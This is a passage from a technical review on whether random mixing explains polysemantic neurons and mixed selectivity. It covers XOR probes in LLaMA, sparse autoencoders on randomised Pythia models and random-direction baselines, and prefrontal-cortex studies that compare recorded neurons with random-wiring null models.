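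The shuffled network is weaker evidence than it seems. Each probe had about 2,400 training statements but 5,120 activations per statement. With more activations than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training data, so it could easily miss a weak XOR signal. The training and test statements also weren't independent. If half the statements about India were true, but most of those in the training set were true, then most of those in the test set had to be false. This is probably why some accuracies in the shuffled network fell below 50%.

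The researcher then repeated the comparison with 10,000 inputs, each consisting of generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". This time, probes seem to have had trouble detecting even "true" in the shuffled network. If information about a concept doesn't reach the point in the network where the probe is applied, the probe can't show whether random weights would have mixed that concept with another.

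Results from other models are mixed. Someone who tried a similar test on a different model reported over 90% accuracy for the separate concepts but at most 75% for their XOR. In Pythia-70M, probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

### When does random mixing make XORs readable?

One commenter on the experiment passed simulated inputs of random $+1$s and $-1$s through ten random ReLU blocks, each of which added its output to its input. Probes could read XORs from the result when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter list, but not when every coordinate was a separate concept.

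The earlier calculation for random layers explains why copies help. All the concepts in these inputs are active at once, and the width needed to read a pair grows roughly as $s^2$. If each concept has ten copies, a neuron's weights for them add up and act as one larger weight. An input of the same length then holds a tenth as many concepts, so reading a pair takes about a hundredth as many neurons.

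This makes the failure of the shuffled network harder to interpret. Training may spread a concept over many coordinates, or keep the number of active concepts small, and random mixing in a later layer could then make XORs readable. Shuffling every layer also removes these conditions. But random mixing would need quite favourable conditions to give nearly perfect accuracy. In a layer of 5,000 random ReLU neurons with ten active concepts, the simple readout for the AND of two concepts has noise of about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a fitted probe could do better.

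The XOR signal in LLaMA does look like a by-product in one respect, which is that it is weak. Suppose someone trains a probe for concept A only on inputs without concept B. On these inputs, "A" and "A XOR B" always agree, so the probe relies on both directions. Once B is present, they always disagree. If activity varies $r$ times as much along the XOR direction as along A's direction, and the two are perpendicular, the probe's margin is

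$$1 + r^2 \ \text{ without B}, \qquad 1 - r^2 \ \text{ with B}.$$

At $r = 1$, the probe would have to guess whenever B is present. At $r = 0.5$, it would keep 60% of its margin and still classify correctly. In LLaMA, a truth probe trained only on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" appeared only along directions with less variation than the directions for the two separate concepts.

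A weak signal could come from random mixing that the model doesn't use, as Hänni and colleagues suggest, or from the sum of many useful quantities. One could test whether random mixing produces the XORs by randomising a single layer and leaving the earlier layers trained, so that the randomised layer receives the concepts in their usual form. Until someone does this, it will remain unclear why these XORs are readable.

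### Sparse autoencoders on randomised Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomised models with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in these versions:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
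| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Gaussian, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian, in the same way | Trained |
| Starting weights | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each version, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per activation and used 32 of them at a time.

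They then tested whether the latents had simple meanings. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent based on text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in each excerpt had activated the latent. The score is the chance that a correctly marked excerpt ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had relatively low explanation scores, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed in larger models.

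The control's layers are fully trained, but the same word gets a different embedding every time it appears, and the latents become almost impossible to explain. The randomised versions have no trained layers, but each word always has the same embedding. So the high scores depend heavily on whether a token is represented consistently, and a random network preserves that consistency.

Individual latents in networks with random weights can respond to a word regardless of its meaning. One latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B responds to "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. Another responds to "papers" in the sense of sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. In a re-randomised version of the model, a latent responds to "Stark" in Starkville, "Stark Raving" and Tony Stark. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to separate word detectors like these from mixed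 neurons.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. Let $p_t$ be token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation across its top examples. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

Entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation and $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ if eight tokens contribute equally. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise this way, because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

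High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents a meaningful concept, since the control's latents had high entropy too. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and good explanations. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations. Heap and colleagues call their entropy measure preliminary, but it showed a difference that the average explanation score did not.

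Heap and colleagues' choice of random baseline also matters for the strict random features hypothesis, which concerns a network's own starting weights. On several measures, the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models with starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the sizes of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from the starting sizes. Part of the resemblance may therefore depend on weight sizes that training produced.

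### How could random layers preserve or create superposition?

Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why random networks might have interpretable latents. The input may already be in superposition and pass through the network largely intact, or the network may make the input look more superposed than it was.

Preservation is easy to see for a layer without an activation function. If the input is a sum of concept directions, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, then

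$$Wx = \sum_i f_i\, (W d_i).$$

The directions change but the strengths $f_i$ stay the same, so if only a few concepts are active in the input, the output is still a sum of a few directions.

A ReLU complicates this, but not as much as one might expect. If the layer has no offsets and only one concept is active, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i W d_i) = f_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W d_i) \quad \text{for } f_i > 0,$$

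so the output still lies along one fixed direction. When two concepts are active, the output is no longer exactly the sum of their separate outputs. If one is much stronger than the other, though, it stays close to the stronger one's direction. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts in two dimensions, whose strengths are usually small but occasionally very large. The inputs form three arms, one per concept. After a small random network, the arms are still there, with fewer points between them.

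A random ReLU layer also keeps unrelated concepts separate. For two inputs of length one at right angles, the product of a neuron's outputs averages $1/(2\pi)$, as given earlier, which is the square of the neuron's average output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. In a wide layer, the two concepts are therefore almost at right angles again once an autoencoder subtracts each neuron's average output.

To test whether random networks can also create sparse structure, Heap and colleagues generated data with 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five concepts active at a time. For comparison, they used Gaussian data with the same mean and spread but no concepts. They passed both datasets through a random network with one hidden layer, trained autoencoders on the data from before and after the network, and measured how sparsely the autoencoders could reconstruct it.

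Before passing through the random network, the data with concepts could be reconstructed much more sparsely than the Gaussian data. Afterwards, the difference was small. The random network's output was fairly sparse whether or not the input contained concepts. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

An autoencoder's success at sparse reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a layer represents many real concepts. Heap and colleagues found some support for both preservation and creation, but did not determine which matters more in language models. The overlap between single-token latents and the words in the text suggests preservation explains at least part of their main result.

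### Autoencoders with random directions

An autoencoder might also score well without finding the directions a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomising parts of the autoencoder and leaving the language model trained. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the directions could change freely, but random weights determined which inputs activated each latent.

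The researchers compared these with ordinary autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their headline scores were close:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

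However, the baseline scores for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose directions could move, and its limit of 0.8 still lets latents learn a good deal about a concept. Gemma's autoencoder had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. A given concept direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a uniformly random direction, and about 0.09 with the nearest of 73,728 such directions. But a latent that starts at right angles to the concept can turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its own starting direction.

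With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept reading hardly changed. At one sparsity level, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

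Even 0.58 is less impressive than it looks, because random directions can reconstruct data with no structure at all. Suppose the activations were pure Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, and the autoencoder used the 160 random directions most closely aligned with each input. Their squared cosine similarities with the input would add up to $S \approx 0.69$. The chosen directions overlap because they all lean towards the same input, so together they explain a share

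$$\frac{S}{1+S} \approx 0.41$$

of the variance. The relevant comparison for a trained autoencoder is therefore this figure rather than zero.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%, mostly those of the common concepts. When all the concepts were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of the directions, while one of the others recovered three of the 3,200.

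Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may train lazily, by learning which of their nearly random directions to switch on for each input. They haven't confirmed this, and even if it's true, it wouldn't show whether the language model trained lazily, since they used an ordinary trained model throughout. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

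The problem also appears outside language. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) examined a network that processes particle-physics data. Its controls were an untrained copy of the network and the trained activations with each coordinate shuffled separately. Shuffling keeps the distribution of values in each coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates. Standard measures of autoencoder quality didn't separate the trained network from the controls. The study therefore also tested whether each latent affects the network's output, matches a known physical quantity and reappears with a different random seed.

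### Earlier comparisons that did find a difference

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret these latents. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens does alone.

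This finding is easier to reconcile with the later work than the headline results suggest. In both cases, the random model produced mainly word detectors. Bricken and colleagues also examined the other features and found little that made sense, but word detectors get full credit in an average explanation score. Their model was also small, and Heap and colleagues found the clearest gap between random and trained networks in small models.

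Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest text is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare, so the input contains less structure for a random network to preserve.

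### From latents back to neurons

A latent can have one meaning even in a layer where almost every neuron has many. Suppose a random neuron fires for any token whose weighted sum is more than three standard deviations above the mean. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would fire for about 67 of them on average, and those tokens need not have anything in common. An autoencoder trained on the same layer could still find a latent for each common token by combining many neurons.

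A random network can also yield clear latents behind mixed neurons, so finding them doesn't show that training put the concepts into superposition. Nor does it support the strict random features hypothesis, because two layers can get the same average score even if training left one layer's starting weights unchanged and completely replaced the other's. Most of the autoencoders described here also read the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status, rather than the neurons that follow an activation function.

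The entropy results show that training adds concepts the random models lacked, but not how any one neuron came to mix them. Trained early layers could build a concept such as "economic development" and pass it to a later neuron whose input weights were still close to random. That neuron would then mix learned concepts by chance. Randomising the whole network can't test for this, because it also removes the learned concepts.

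## Do neurons in the brain look randomly connected?

Neuroscientists have compared single neurons with models of random wiring, a comparison that the studies of randomised language models did not make. Neuroscientists have no record of a brain's starting weights, so they have to model what random wiring would produce. Much of this work concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and rule-following. Many neurons there have mixed selectivity.

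### How many dimensions does prefrontal activity have?

In 2013, researchers analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four and had to remember them in order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched the first (recognition) or looked at the two objects in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

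The researchers estimated the dimension of the activity by counting the classifications that a linear readout could learn. During the delay after the second object, the count came close to $2^{24}$, which means the activity had the maximum dimension of 24. The activity of simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable had fewer than eight dimensions. For populations larger than 237 neurons, the researchers added artificial neurons by swapping the object labels in real neurons' responses. This assumes that a neuron that prefers object A has counterparts that prefer B, C and D.

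When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimension fell well below that task's maximum of 12, although a readout could still identify both objects. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they removed the linear part. So the nonlinear mixing weakened on error trials, but the monkeys didn't seem to have forgotten the objects.

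Random wiring could produce 24 dimensions, but so could 24 groups of neurons, each responding to a single condition. The researchers ruled out such groups because most neurons responded to many conditions. They couldn't rule out learned mixtures, which can be as varied as random ones.

Other recordings show much less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a neuron's preference for a location changed between the first and second stimulus of a trial. The preference changed in 8.7% of 404 prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of 654 neurons in the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain. The test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so chance alone could produce the parietal figure.

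They also found no drop in mixing on error trials, but there was little mixing even on correct trials. Their measure, an F-ratio, averages about 1 when there is no mixing, and in prefrontal neurons it was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. This result therefore doesn't contradict the 2013 finding, though it does suggest that monkeys can perform some working-memory tasks with little nonlinear mixing.

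### A null model of random selectivity

To test for randomness directly, researchers need a null model, a description of what the data would look like if selectivity were random. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses one for a task with two colours and two shapes. The first step is to fit each neuron's firing rate $r$ with

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_c\, c + \beta_s\, s + \beta_x\, cs + \text{noise},$$

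where $c$ is $+1$ for one colour and $-1$ for the other, and $s$ does the same for shape. The product $cs$ represents the XOR of the two. Each neuron becomes a point with coordinates $(\beta_c, \beta_s, \beta_x)$.

The null model draws points from a spherical Gaussian distribution whose variance is the average variance of the three coefficients in the data. The test compares covariance matrices, which record how much each coefficient varies and how they vary together. Repeating the draw 1,000 times shows how much a random population typically differs from a perfect sphere. With 94 neurons, each variance differs from its true value by about $\sqrt{2/94}$, or 15%, by chance alone.

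This is a model of random selectivity, which is not the same as random wiring. Take a ReLU neuron with no threshold and random Gaussian weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ for colour and shape. Its coefficients are

$$\beta_c = \tfrac12 w_c, \qquad \beta_s = \tfrac12 w_s, \qquad \beta_x = \pm\tfrac12 \min(|w_c|, |w_s|),$$

where the sign of $\beta_x$ is positive if the two weights have the same sign. The variance of $\beta_x$ is only $1 - 2/\pi$, or 36%, of the variance of the other two. With 94 such neurons, the test would probably reject randomness even though every weight is random.

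The test can also miss structure. If the population consists of four equal groups, each responding to just one combination of colour and shape, the groups lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. Their covariance matrix is then exactly the same as for points spread evenly over a sphere.

| Population | Variance for colour | Variance for shape | Variance for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical null model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
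| Random ReLU neurons, no threshold | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Four groups, one per combination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons selective only for XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A test that measures the angle between each neuron and its nearest neighbours could detect the four groups. Measurement noise is a harder problem because, in a balanced experiment, it adds about the same variance to all three coefficients, which makes any population look rounder. Failing to reject the null model is therefore weak evidence that selectivity is random.

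### Prefrontal neurons mix more than a random model

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) tested random wiring more directly by simulating it in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*. They used the recordings from the two-object task and kept the 90 neurons with enough trials and spikes. A neuron had pure selectivity if its firing depended on the task, the first object or the second object, and mixed selectivity if its firing depended nonlinearly on a combination of these. A neuron could have both types of selectivity.

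Seventy-seven neurons had pure selectivity and 46 had mixed selectivity. Some of the mixed neurons are probably false positives, because the researchers tested four kinds of combination at the 5% level, and about 17 of 90 neurons would count as mixed even if none were. The comparison with the model is still fair, because the researchers applied the same tests to simulated neurons with the same amount of noise.

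They also measured how unevenly the neurons' preferences were distributed. The value for the recorded neurons was 186, well above the values for shuffled data but far below the 707 for an artificial population with three distinct cell types. So the prefrontal neurons had some structure but did not fall into clear classes.

In the simulation, each value of each variable had its own group of 50 to 80 input neurons. Each input neuron connected to each simulated prefrontal neuron with probability 0.25, and the weights were random and never negative. Lindsay and colleagues varied the threshold, the spread of the weights and other settings, but no combination matched all the measures at once. When the share of neurons with pure selectivity was right, mixed selectivity and structure were both too low. Raising the threshold increased mixing but soon gave every neuron pure selectivity.

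Random wiring produces too little mixing because of noise. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds a threshold. Switching one variable from its weaker to its stronger value adds 1 to the input, and switching the other adds 4, so the four conditions give inputs of 0, 1, 4 and 5 relative to the lowest. If the threshold is between 1 and 4, the neuron responds only to the second variable. To respond only to the highest combination, it needs a threshold between 4 and 5, which is a narrower range. Noise acts like a moving threshold, so it destroys the mixed response much more easily than the pure one.

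In general, if the smaller difference is $x$ and the larger is $y$, the range of thresholds is $y - x$ for pure selectivity and $x$ for this kind of mixed selectivity. Pure selectivity is more robust when $y > 2x$, which is true of 59% of neurons with Gaussian weights.

Lindsay and colleagues then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections that help make a neuron fire grow stronger. For each neuron, they found the three input groups with the largest total weight, increased those weights by 20%, and rescaled all the neuron's weights to keep their sum constant. The best match came after six such steps:

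| Selectivity | Recorded neurons | Model after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pure only | 36% | 25% |
| Mixed only | 1% | 4% |
| Both | 50% | 54% |
| Neither | 13% | 16% |

The match is imperfect, especially in the first row, but much better than the random model's. After six steps, the favoured weights had roughly tripled relative to the others. This is a moderate departure from random wiring, and chance still determines which inputs each neuron favours. In that respect the model resembles incidental polysemanticity, though it was not designed to test whether neurons were scarce.

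The learning rule also matters. When Lindsay and colleagues made each neuron strengthen one input group from each variable, nearly all the neurons became mixed, compared with about half in the recordings. Choosing the strongest groups regardless of variable fitted the recordings better. It is also more biologically plausible, because the choice doesn't depend on what the inputs represent.

### A random network that matches recordings from mice

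Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, reached a more favourable conclusion about random wiring. They started with published recordings from the parietal cortex of mice judging whether a series of flashes or clicks was fast or slow. Both excitatory neurons, which make others more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to, fired differently depending on the mouse's choice. Neurons that preferred the same choice also had more strongly correlated activity. Specially wired pools of neurons for each choice would be a natural explanation.

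Sederberg and Nemenman instead simulated a recurrent network and connected each pair of neurons at random with probability 0.2. They gave it pulses at an average of 8 or 16 per second and scaled the pulses so that overall activity was the same at both rates. Random differences in wiring made the network amplify some patterns of activity more than others, and which patterns grew depended on the pulse rate. As a result, individual neurons responded more strongly to either fast or slow pulses.

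A linear readout identified the pulse rate with 69% to 86% accuracy in different random networks, compared with about 70% to 85% accuracy for identifying the mice's choices from their recorded activity. The model neurons' average selectivity was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.1 to 0.16 in the recordings. As in the mice, neurons with the same preference had more strongly correlated activity than those with different preferences, but the correlations were higher than in real neurons because the model had no internal noise.

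The simulated wiring even looked organised, although it began as random. Inhibitory neurons connected to 24% of excitatory neurons with the opposite preference but only 18% of those with the same preference. Nobody designed this difference. It appears when neurons are sorted by preference, because an inhibitory neuron tends to give its targets the opposite preference to its own. A researcher who found the same bias in a brain could easily mistake it for the product of learning or development.

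However, this task has only one variable, so the model tests whether random wiring can produce selectivity, not whether it explains mixed selectivity. Matching the data also doesn't rule out specially wired pools, so Sederberg and Nemenman propose testing for them by changing the task. When they changed the pulse rates to 10 and 20 per second, an average of 22% of neurons in the model gained or lost selectivity. If fixed pools represented the two choices, the same neurons should stay selective.

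### What changes as animals learn?

If random wiring alone explains mixed selectivity, mixing should be present before an animal learns the task. Lindsay and colleagues instead predict that learning increases mixed selectivity and slightly reduces pure selectivity. Recordings before and after training agree with them only in part. In one study they cite, the share of prefrontal neurons with pure selectivity fell after training. In another, it became much easier to tell from prefrontal activity whether two stimuli matched, but slightly harder to tell which stimuli they were. Lindsay and colleagues' model predicts that both should become easier.

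*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared mice that had learned to match two cues in a maze with mice that ran through the same maze without having to make a choice. It found that mixed-selectivity cells in the posterior cortex emerged through learning, which counts against the idea that a fixed random projection of the visual cues is enough. But the untrained mice had no reason to remember the first cue, so random wiring would have had no memory of it to mix with a visual cue.

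*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) followed two monkeys' learning from the first session. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two determined whether they got a reward. They only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. The researchers recorded 376 neurons during learning and divided the sessions into four stages.

In the first stage, the neurons' selectivity was consistent with the spherical null model, and a readout could detect colour, shape and their XOR. By the fourth stage, colour and shape were harder to read out, and so was the shape's width, which never affected the reward. XOR was about as easy to read out as before. The neurons' selectivity had moved away from the null model and towards XOR alone. Dimension, measured by the average accuracy of readouts for 35 ways of dividing the stimuli, also fell.

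The early readability of XOR fits random nonlinear mixing well. But some learning may already have taken place during the first stage, which included each monkey's first three to five sessions, with at least 800 trials per session. The researchers also moved the electrodes between sessions, so they compared different neurons at each stage and couldn't track whether individual neurons lost a random mixture.

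A second experiment makes it less likely that the random-looking stage is simply the state before learning. When the monkeys saw two new colours under the same rule, prefrontal selectivity was clearly not random at first, because many neurons distinguished new colours from familiar ones. It looked random in the second stage and then became more structured. Over the same period, neurons began to respond similarly to corresponding new and old colours, and the correlation between their selectivities for the two colour pairs rose from $-0.15$ to 0.37.

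The researchers also trained artificial networks of 400 neurons whose selectivity was random at the start. The neurons stayed randomly mixed when training minimised only prediction error, but became selective for just the relevant variable when training also penalised activity. The brain's need to save energy could have a similar effect. XOR was already one of the networks' inputs, so the experiment shows how training can remove irrelevant selectivity, not how neurons learn to compute XOR.

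Learning can make selectivity less random while increasing the number of neurons that researchers classify as mixed. A neuron that responds only to the XOR of colour and shape is nonlinearly mixed by the usual statistical test, because its response depends on a combination of the two. But it is selective for exactly one useful quantity, like the neurons in Chan's example that represent the sum of two numbers. This way of classifying neurons partly explains why the results above may seem to conflict with evidence that mixing increases during learning. Dang and colleagues, for example, cite an earlier study from their laboratory in which nonlinear mixed selectivity emerged in the prefrontal cortex after monkeys learned working-memory tasks.

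*Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that nearby neurons had similar selectivity even in untrained monkeys. This is evidence against a model in which every neuron draws its inputs independently, but nearby neurons could still receive random mixtures if they shared many of the same inputs.

Training can also affect neurons' responses outside the task being learned. *Prefrontal cortical plasticity during learning of cognitive tasks* recorded from two monkeys throughout training and found changes in firing rates, correlations and the number of active neurons. These changes also appeared in a control task that stayed the same. A before-and-after comparison can therefore pick up general effects of training as well as changes specific to the new task.

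Other recent work looks at populations rather than single neurons. *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026) describes monkeys learning whether leftward or rightward choices currently earned more. Their prefrontal activity traced curves that represented evidence and choice, and these curves shifted when the reward context changed. Random wiring could also produce such a shift if context were simply an extra input to every neuron. Wójcik, Li and colleagues (2025) studied similar questions in people in *Working memory shapes neural geometry in human EEG over learning*. EEG measures the combined activity of many neurons through the scalp, so it can't show whether single neurons are mixed.

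### Using these tests on artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can build a better null model than neuroscientists can, because they know a layer's inputs and often its starting weights. Lindsay and colleagues had to assume that the inputs to prefrontal neurons were unmixed. Researchers who pass a layer's real inputs through its starting weights, as in the protocol above, don't have to assume unmixed inputs or a spherical cloud.

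The comparison should cover several measures, since the random model of prefrontal neurons could match some of them but never all together. A random layer might have the same share of mixed neurons as a trained one but differ in which concepts its neurons combine. Ostojic and Fusi suggest analysing connections in the same way as activity, by plotting each neuron's input and readout weights as a point. However, Sederberg and Nemenman's network shows that patterns in the weights can appear simply because researchers have sorted neurons by their responses.

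The brain experiments provide much less evidence about learned superposition. They involve only a few variables, whereas a language model may represent thousands of concepts. The 24 conditions of the two-object task need at most 24 dimensions, far fewer than the number of recorded neurons, so the task itself doesn't create a shortage of neurons. The same neurons presumably represent many other things in the animal's life, but nobody has a list of these other things.

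Task variables are also almost never sparse. Every trial has a colour and a shape, whereas most text contains no Korean or HTTP requests. In the quadratic model described earlier, concepts share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. A variable that is $+1$ on half the trials and $-1$ on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, so the model predicts it will get either a full dimension or none. To test learned superposition in animals, researchers would need a task with many variables, most of them absent on any given trial, and enough trials to measure noisy neurons' responses to each one.
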